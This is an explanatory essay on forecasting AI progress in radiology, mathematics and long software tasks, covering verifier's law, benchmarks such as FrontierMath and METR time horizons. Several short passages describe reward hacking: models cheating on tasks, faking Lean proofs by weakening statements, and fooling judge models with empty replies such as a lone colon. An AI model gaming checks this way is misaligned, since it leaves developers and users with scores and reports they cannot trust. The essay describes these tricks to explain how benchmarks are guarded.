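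Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice concerned the whole job, and it depended on further assumptions that had little to do with neural networks: that reading images makes up most of the work, that regulators and insurers would let software work alone, and that demand for scans would not grow much.

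The prediction about the task has a narrow and a broad reading. The narrow one is that some program would beat radiologists at finding one disease in a test, which came true almost at once. In 2017, CheXNet, a network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The five-year forecast was wrong if it meant that AI would interpret the whole range of scans better than radiologists do. If "completely obvious" meant a probability of 95%, the squared error is 0.0025 on the narrow reading and 0.90 on the broad one.

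### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening is among the narrow tasks with the most data. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial there randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI support, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

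The AI system's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*. It gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

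The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI support was non-inferior, meaning no more than 20% worse, a margin fixed in advance. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI support passed. But the interval also includes 1, and the results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase. The trial therefore does not establish that AI support reduces interval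 cancers, and AusDoc's headline is too strong.

The evidence that AI support finds more cancers at screening is stronger. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI support detected 29% more cancers. It is less clear how much the extra detections are worth. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike, but adding the interval cancers gives totals of about 420 and 355. Some of the 65 additional cancers would probably have appeared after the two years, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused any harm, but detecting them also raises the measured sensitivity.

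The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings of mammograms, and it could. A radiologist still read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial did not test AI against radiologists. The number of readings fell by 44%, close to the 45% expected if nine tenths of the women had one reading instead of two. MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported by the time of its final results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. It was also confined to one country, so the results might differ where only one radiologist normally reads each scan.

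### General models on difficult scans

Most specialised programs answer one question about one type of image. Mousa notes that about 60% of the approved models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of US imaging. MindsDB argued that if a network could beat the average radiologist at detecting breast cancer, a larger one could do the same for other soft tissues. A larger network may be able to do this, but someone still has to collect and label enough scans of each condition.

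General-purpose models such as ChatGPT might remove the need for a separate program for each question. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five of these models on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, asking for the single most specific diagnosis. An exact answer earned a full mark and a partly correct one earned half.

Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%, while the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. The radiologists who selected the cases kept only those that could be diagnosed from the image alone, so missing context does not explain the gap. GPT-5 also performed about equally well at different levels of reasoning effort. This suggests that its main difficulty was recognizing what the scans showed.

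The gap had narrowed three months after the test of GPT-5. In November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51%, higher than the trainees. The team has since revised the benchmark to also measure how confident a model is and whether it will leave a case to a human. Many models gave wrong findings with full confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

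Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, found that newer models still do badly on cases chosen to be hard for them. They tested seven systems on 32 real cases, most of them involving bones and joints. The systems included ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 but not GPT-6 Astra. Each case had a feature that clinicians expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss. The systems passed between 16% and 25% of the cases, and there were 11 cases that none of them passed.

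On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. A hospital that used a second model to check the first would therefore get less protection than it might expect. Sharma and colleagues also presented six of the scenarios both as multiple choice and as open questions, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed with the format.

These pass rates do not measure how well the models read ordinary scans. Many of the questions asked for a treatment plan, so a model could read the image correctly and still fail. Sharma and colleagues give no score for doctors on the same cases, and one of the researchers works for FutrBridge, which invites AI developers to test their models on the unpublished cases. ClinEdge also differs too much from RadLE to show whether models have improved since 2025. But together, the two tests make it hard to argue that general models had matched radiologists across the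 whole range of scans by October 2026.

### The job

Radiologists have done well since Hinton's forecast. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had more than 400 of them in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Lohr. It was also using more than 250 AI models, many in radiology. Mousa reports that US radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, the shortage would now be worse.

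Part of the explanation is that radiologists do much more than read images. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images. They spent the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, the same radiologists could handle about 1.56 times as many scans (1 divided by 0.64). Demand would have to grow by 56% to keep them all busy. It could grow that much, since imaging per insured American grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008, when digital systems were making scans faster to read. The 36% figure is old, however, and radiologists who work remotely may spend nearly all their time on images. Scores that treat a job as a list of tasks have the same problem, because calculating them requires knowing how much each task matters.

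Law and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. In the United States, software that works without a doctor must meet a much higher standard than software that assists one, and some malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. Some hospital managers think these rules are now the main obstacle to replacing radiologists. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, has claimed that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this.

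Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their job looked especially vulnerable to AI, so he takes its survival as a reason to be confident that AI will not displace people in other jobs. But AI has not taken over the reading of scans, so the employment figures are weak evidence of what would happen to radiologists if it did, and even weaker evidence about jobs without similar legal protection.

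### Hinton's defence

Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said in another discussion that he was off by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years moves the date to 2031, and tripling the ten years he also mentioned moves it to 2046.

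The defence is reasonable as far as image analysis goes. In tests on many single findings, programs now match or beat radiologists, and AI can take over most second readings in a screening programme. On one difficult test, general models went from scoring well below trainees to slightly above them within months. These results are in the direction Hinton expected, and the rules of thumb correctly identified tasks with one image, one question and many labelled examples.

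But being "right about the direction" is a low standard, since few people in 2016 expected computers to get worse at reading scans. Hinton's forecast was notable for its date, which was wrong, and its confidence, which was excessive. Being right about the direction also doesn't justify his advice about training. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert quoted in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, says that the people making such predictions understood computer vision but not radiology.

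Hinton's current, more modest forecast is that within a few years "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" will do most interpretation of medical images. Mousa cites an estimate that about 48% of US radiologists used AI at all in 2024, but it doesn't measure how many scans they used it for, which we would need to know to test the forecast.

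## Mathematics and programming

In mathematics and programming, developers can often train AI with few solved examples, because a computer can check an answer that no expert has seen. Medical software, by contrast, needs experts to label thousands of scans before training can begin. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. From this he predicted that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

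### Verifier's law

Wei compares the work of checking a solution with the work of producing one. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any user can quickly tell whether it is working. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to solve. To check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, a person more or less has to add them again. Some proposals are much harder to check than to make. Anyone can recommend a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

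People can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of test cases does the same for many programming exercises.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train for. The table applies them to a competition problem and to the diet.

| Property | Meaning | Competition problem with an answer key | New diet |
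|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Partly, since people may care about different health effects |
| Fast | Checking a solution takes seconds | Yes | No |
| Scalable | A checker can handle many solutions at once | Yes | Only with many more volunteers |
| Low noise | The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution | Mostly, though bad reasoning can reach the right number | No, since people differ and don't always keep to a diet |
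| Graded reward | It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse | No, an answer is right or wrong | Yes, for example by blood pressure |

Wei believes the law mainly because a fast and accurate check lets a network go through a great many rounds of training and learn a lot from each. He also points out that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI systems have solved most of those benchmarks. This second argument is weaker because, as he notes, benchmarks that are slow or contentious to score rarely become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks to compare with the easy-to-check ones.

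### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The training method behind the law is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a person scores each attempt. One problem in the style of a school competition is to count the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Of the 999 integers, 499 are multiples of 2 and 199 are multiples of 5. Subtracting both counts removes the 99 multiples of 10 twice, so they have to be added back once, which gives 400.

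In a common version of the method, training on this problem goes as follows:

1. **Attempts.** The language model writes eight complete solutions. It chooses its words partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. **Checking.** A program extracts the final number from each solution and compares it with 400. Two solutions are right and receive a reward of 1. The other six receive 0, perhaps because they forgot to add back the 99 and answered 301.
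3. **Comparison.** The average reward is 0.25. The two right solutions are 0.75 above it and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below it.
4. **Update.** The training procedure makes the words of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences.
5. **Repetition.** The model moves on to other problems and later makes new attempts with its updated settings.

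The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this kind of training, with rewards based on simple rules, raised one model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 16% to more than 70%.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for forecasting. A solution that reaches 400 through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. And if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem, however good the checker is. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of eight attempts has only about a 0.8% chance of containing a success.

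### AlphaEvolve

A checker can also guide a search without retraining the language model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Wei considers perhaps the best public example of his idea, improves computer programs this way. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores results. AlphaEvolve gives a language model some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and the model proposes changes. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores each new version and keeps promising ones to build on.

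One problem AlphaEvolve worked on was to find the smallest regular hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. The scoring program checks that the small hexagons don't overlap or stick out, and then measures the large one. This takes very little time, and every valid arrangement gets a graded score. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with an outer side of 3.931, compared with 3.943 for the previous best known.

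In ordinary machine learning, a program that does well only on its training problem has failed. Wei observes that this doesn't matter here, because the person who poses an unsolved problem wants that one solution. The approach needs someone to write the scoring program first, much as AlphaZero needed a simulator of its game.

### The MATH forecasts

Forecasts about mathematics benchmarks allow a test of whether easily checked tasks fall as fast as the law suggests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters gave these central estimates for June 2022:

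| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising images that someone has altered to cause errors | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. They had not expected a score of 52% on MATH until June 2025, so progress was about three years ahead of their forecast.

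Part of the error was due to unlucky timing. The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The law would have been only moderately useful to these forecasters. It suggests optimism about all four benchmarks, because a computer can score them all. That was correct for MATH, but progress on one of the others was slower than expected. Minerva's jump came from Google training the model on a large amount of mathematical text and having it write out its reasoning, not from reinforcement learning with a checker.

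The checker contributed more to the next record, a score of 69.6% by a version of GPT-4 in June 2023 (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). OpenAI's researchers had the model generate solutions to training problems, kept those with the right final answer, and trained it on them. They did this only to teach it a consistent layout, but Steinhardt suspects it also improved accuracy.

Forecasters did much better in this second round. Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to the actual score or a lower one. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus was slightly too optimistic. On the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, its median was 76.3% and the middle half of its distribution ran from 70.7% to 79.5%. The news of Minerva probably helped. In the first stage of a separate tournament, forecasters selected for their accuracy in other fields had given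 only a 5% chance that the score would pass 55% by 2024. According to Steinhardt, they had failed to predict Minerva.

Forecasters also had to know which tools the question allowed, as with the harness for ARC-AGI-3. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH. Steinhardt's question did not allow calculators, because a program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

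### FrontierMath

As models approached the maximum score on MATH, the research organisation Epoch AI made a much harder benchmark called FrontierMath. Its original problems typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Forecasters underestimated progress here as well. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey, taken when the record was 2%, that asked participants to predict the best score at the end of 2025. OpenAI's model o3 passed their median prediction by the end of 2024, with 24%. That score calls for some caution because OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions.

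The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% in July 2025. By January 2026 the record had risen from 19% to 31%, or 15 of 48 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the technology news site QbitAI reported, and then solved the last problem that no model had solved.

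The first and last scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026 to fix errors in 42% of its problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. But those errors can't explain most of a rise from 5% to nearly 100%. Tier 4 is good evidence for Wei's law, because its answers were easy to check, its problems were extremely hard, and AI systems solved them within 14 months. A forecaster relying on the law alone would have expected AI systems to solve them eventually, but would not have known whether it would take one year or ten.

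### Erdős problems

Tier 4 problems have answers that their authors already know, but nobody has an answer key for an open problem. Most open problems also ask for a proof of a general statement rather than a number or an object that a program could test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addresses this with Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A mathematician states the conjecture in Lean, the AI system writes a proof or disproof, and a program checks every step. An open problem stated this way has most of Wei's properties, although a failed proof still earns no partial credit.

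FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of 72 hours and $300 of computing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and the other four models solved none.

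Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised the number of problems solved to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Nearly all of that money went on failed attempts. Astra solved problem 74 in six out of six attempts and problem 548 in one out of three. It never solved most of the other problems.

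These scores probably understate Astra's mathematical ability, since a model may find a proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean. An earlier OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper cited without proof.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems from across mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

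The fixed-budget score of 3% measures what one available model does unaided for $300, while the later figure of 17 out of 68, or 25%, counts every solution by anyone, regardless of cost or the number of failed attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems and produced results for 372 of them, or roughly 9%, and that OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of those 372.

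Even so, solving 9% of a large set of research problems is a lot. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) reported that in January 2026 a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, with most of the successes on easier problems. The two sets of problems differ, so the comparison is rough.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, mentions that researchers have since verified the proof but does not explain how. Forecasters should wait for a fuller account before counting the result.

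### The words "possible to solve"

Wei's prediction covers only tasks that are possible to solve, which could make it impossible to refute. If AI never solves some easily checked problem, a defender of the prediction can reply that the problem had no solution. For open problems, that may be true. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, so that neither a proof nor a disproof exists. For Epoch AI's earlier set of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, the designers estimated that 10% to 40% had no solution of the required kind.

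Wei believes that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years". A forecaster can check this for problems with known solutions, such as those in Tier 4.

Comparing equally difficult tasks would be a better test, since under the law AI should solve the more checkable ones first. Such comparisons are hard to find. A counterexample is often easier to check than a general proof, yet Leech and colleagues count counterexamples for only 21% of the problems in OpenAI's release. This isn't evidence against the law unless we know how many of the 4,000 problems had a counterexample to find.

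The law also does little to help rank tasks that are all checkable. Mathematics and software engineering both have automatic checkers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra set a record on an index of mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the corresponding index for software engineering.

Because training reinforces successful attempts, whether current models ever solve a problem seems a more useful condition than whether it is "possible to solve". Training would have something to reinforce on a problem like number 548, which Astra solved once in three attempts, but not on a problem where every attempt has failed, however good the checker. Training on easier problems may eventually make the hard ones solvable, but how long this takes depends on how much the skills carry over, which the law does not address.

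### When checking is the hard part

Some critics of the idea that verification is easier than solving point out that it fails for many ordinary properties. For example, someone can produce a number with exactly two prime factors in about a second by picking two 300-digit primes and multiplying them. If she publishes only the product, a stranger has no practical way to confirm that it has two prime factors rather than three.

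The usual answer is that the stranger should refuse the number until she hands over the two primes, after which the number is quick to check. A Lean proof works the same way, because the author must supply everything the checker needs. This is a good answer wherever such a certificate exists.

Software often has no complete check for correctness. An engineer can usually test a claim that a program has a security flaw by carrying out the attack. But a claim that the program has no flaws covers every possible input, and ordinary tests try only a few of them. In Wei's website example, a user can see that photographs load but not whether a stranger could read her messages. Wei's law implies that AI should become good at finding flaws sooner than at writing software without them.

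### Faulty checkers

Even a fast automatic check may be wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known programming benchmark, a system is given a real bug report from open-source software and must fix the code, which is then checked by running tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty tests could have lowered models' scores by up to 16 percentage points.

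The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. It was therefore unclear whether a given score was too high or too low, and OpenAI stopped regarding the benchmark as a useful measure of programming ability. Flawed tests are more harmful when developers use them as rewards in training, because the model learns to avoid good repairs that the tests reject and to write more of the bad ones they accept.

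Proof checkers are much more reliable, but FrontierMath Erdős still has to guard against several ways of cheating. A model could prove a similar but easier statement, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an assumption. The benchmark's checker compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof outside the model's reach.

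No such program can decide whether the Lean statement expresses what mathematicians wanted to know. OpenAI released a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that this proof does not match the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). People had to find this mismatch, though it may be harmless, since Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem.

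OpenAI claimed in October to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. Proving this is half of a problem with a million-dollar prize. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof's Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, a proof can pass every check and still not answer the question. A forecaster who asks whether AI will "solve Yang–Mills" should specify the exact theorem, and preferably who will judge it.

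OpenAI's large October release had more ordinary errors. The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which are normal in research mathematics. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so checking the rest depends on mathematicians having time to read them.

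### Learning without an exact checker

Forecasts outside mathematics and programming depend mainly on how far AI can improve where no exact checker exists. A partial substitute is a second model trained to check the first. In the 2023 work that set the MATH record, OpenAI's researchers also trained a model to judge the individual steps of a solution. Using it to choose among many solutions improved the score by about 10% over taking the most common answer, but this result did not count for Steinhardt's question because it broke the rules.

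Rubrics extend the approach to tasks without a single right answer by breaking a vague judgement into smaller ones. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on medical questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A language model wrote a list of criteria for each question, such as whether the answer mentions a particular warning sign. A judge model then checked which criteria an answer met, and the result determined the reward. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, the trained model scored up to about 30% higher than one trained with a single overall grade from a judge.

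This is progress on a task that falls well short of Wei's standards for objective truth and low noise. But HealthBench grades answers with rubrics and a model judge, so the experiment is better evidence that the model learned to satisfy rubrics than that its advice would help patients.

Model judges can also be easy to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that several of them often accepted replies consisting only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", with no answer. A model trained with such a judge will tend to learn to give these replies, because training makes rewarded replies more common.

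Human experts are harder to fool but much slower. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, thirty referees assessed 39 proofs written in ordinary prose. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. Models can therefore write proofs that satisfy specialists without a formal check, though the result doesn't show how much of this ability came from training on checkable problems. If skills learned from exact checkers carry over widely, AI is better at hard-to-verify tasks than the law predicts.

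Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true, and no checker measures that. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist quoted by 72news.ru, found that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, simplified his own work, but he is not sure anyone understands the proof yet.

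## Long software and office tasks

When tasks are all easy to check, many forecasters rank them by how long they take a skilled person, and expect AI to solve those that take minutes before those that take days. Richard Ngo built a scale on this idea in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a t-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task.

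On Ngo's scale, a one-minute AGI would beat experts at looking up facts or answering questions about a short text. A one-hour AGI would also beat them at taking exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI would beat them at founding a company. The scale stops at a year because people can nearly always split longer projects into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole.

Ngo expected long tasks to be harder for several reasons. People also struggle to stay coherent over long periods. The longer a language model works, the less its situation resembles anything in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and time per attempt, leaving developers fewer attempts to learn from.

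In 2023 Ngo thought that AI systems were close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He also thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 they would beat any human at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. Testing such claims requires measuring how long tasks take people and how often AI systems succeed at them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

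METR, a non-profit research group, has done this for software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon is not a one-hour AGI on Ngo's scale, because it has to meet a fixed standard rather than beat an expert, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

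According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. One of the longest tasks is to write a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones. It has a 3,000-word specification and took experts nearly 24 hours on average, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates.

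METR times people who are new to the project, so its two-hour tasks are comparable to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. A task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system is harder to divide, since each repair may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous repairs.

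METR then gives the model a set of tools and runs it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two is as big a step as going from one hour to two. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts a 50% and an 80% chance of success. Both refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

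### What the horizons of GPT-5 imply

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original suite, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on the forum LessWrong. These two points determine the whole curve. METR's formula amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness of the curve. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so (137/25)ᵏ = 4. This gives k = ln 4 / ln 5.48, or about 0.81. Every doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about 43%. For a one-hour task, (60/137) raised to the power 0.81 is 0.51, and the chance of success is 1/1.51, or 66%.

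The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. If GPT-5 completes half of all tasks that take 137 minutes, it should complete a quarter of those that take 274. The chance of success on a task of length t is 2 raised to the power −t/h, where h is the half-life. With a half-life of 137 minutes, this falls to 80% at 44 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 25 minutes.

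A constant failure rate is a special case of a formula that Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, use as a check on their own results:

p = exp(−C tᵏ)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. Fitting GPT-5's two horizons requires a k of about 0.67, so the chance of failing in a given minute has to fall as tasks get longer.

| Prediction for GPT-5 | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate |
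|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Success on a one-hour task | 66% | 74% | 67% |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 26% | 9% | 20% |
| 99% horizon | 29 seconds | 2 minutes | 14 seconds |

The mismatch is most likely because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every such task, it would have had the same result in all six runs on only about 3% of them. This mixture of easy and hard tasks also explains the shape of the curve. Success falls quickly at first, as the hard tasks drop out, and then more slowly, because most of the remaining successes are on easy tasks.

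A forecaster who knows what a task involves can therefore do better than one who knows only its length. Estimates at high reliability also depend on which curve is used. All three curves in the table agree at 50%, but their 99% horizons range from 14 seconds to two minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

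On the logistic curve, GPT-5 would complete about 89% of ten-minute tasks. Stronger models came out before the end of 2025, but METR's tasks are tidier than most office work, so Ngo's prediction about ten-minute tasks was probably too optimistic.

### The trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the pace may have quickened to a doubling every four months in 2024. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy Lee gives rounded horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By these figures, the horizon doubled every 5.3 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then twice in the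 next six months.

Lee's figure for GPT-5 is higher than the one in the worked example because METR had since enlarged its task suite. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks and found that the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error.

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI reaches month-long software tasks around May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, AI reaches them around May 2028. Both dates assume that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. It has not yet seen a slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

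The starting point is as uncertain as the pace. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over 14 months of progress at the faster pace.

The interval is so wide because the test has too few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually fails. METR needs such tasks to estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The suite has few very long tasks, and their lengths are more often estimates than measurements. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

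In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent acceleration was real. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she judged her software forecasts much too conservative. She may be right, but the measurement for Opus 4.6 can't confirm it, because its interval includes her whole range from 15 to 40 hours.

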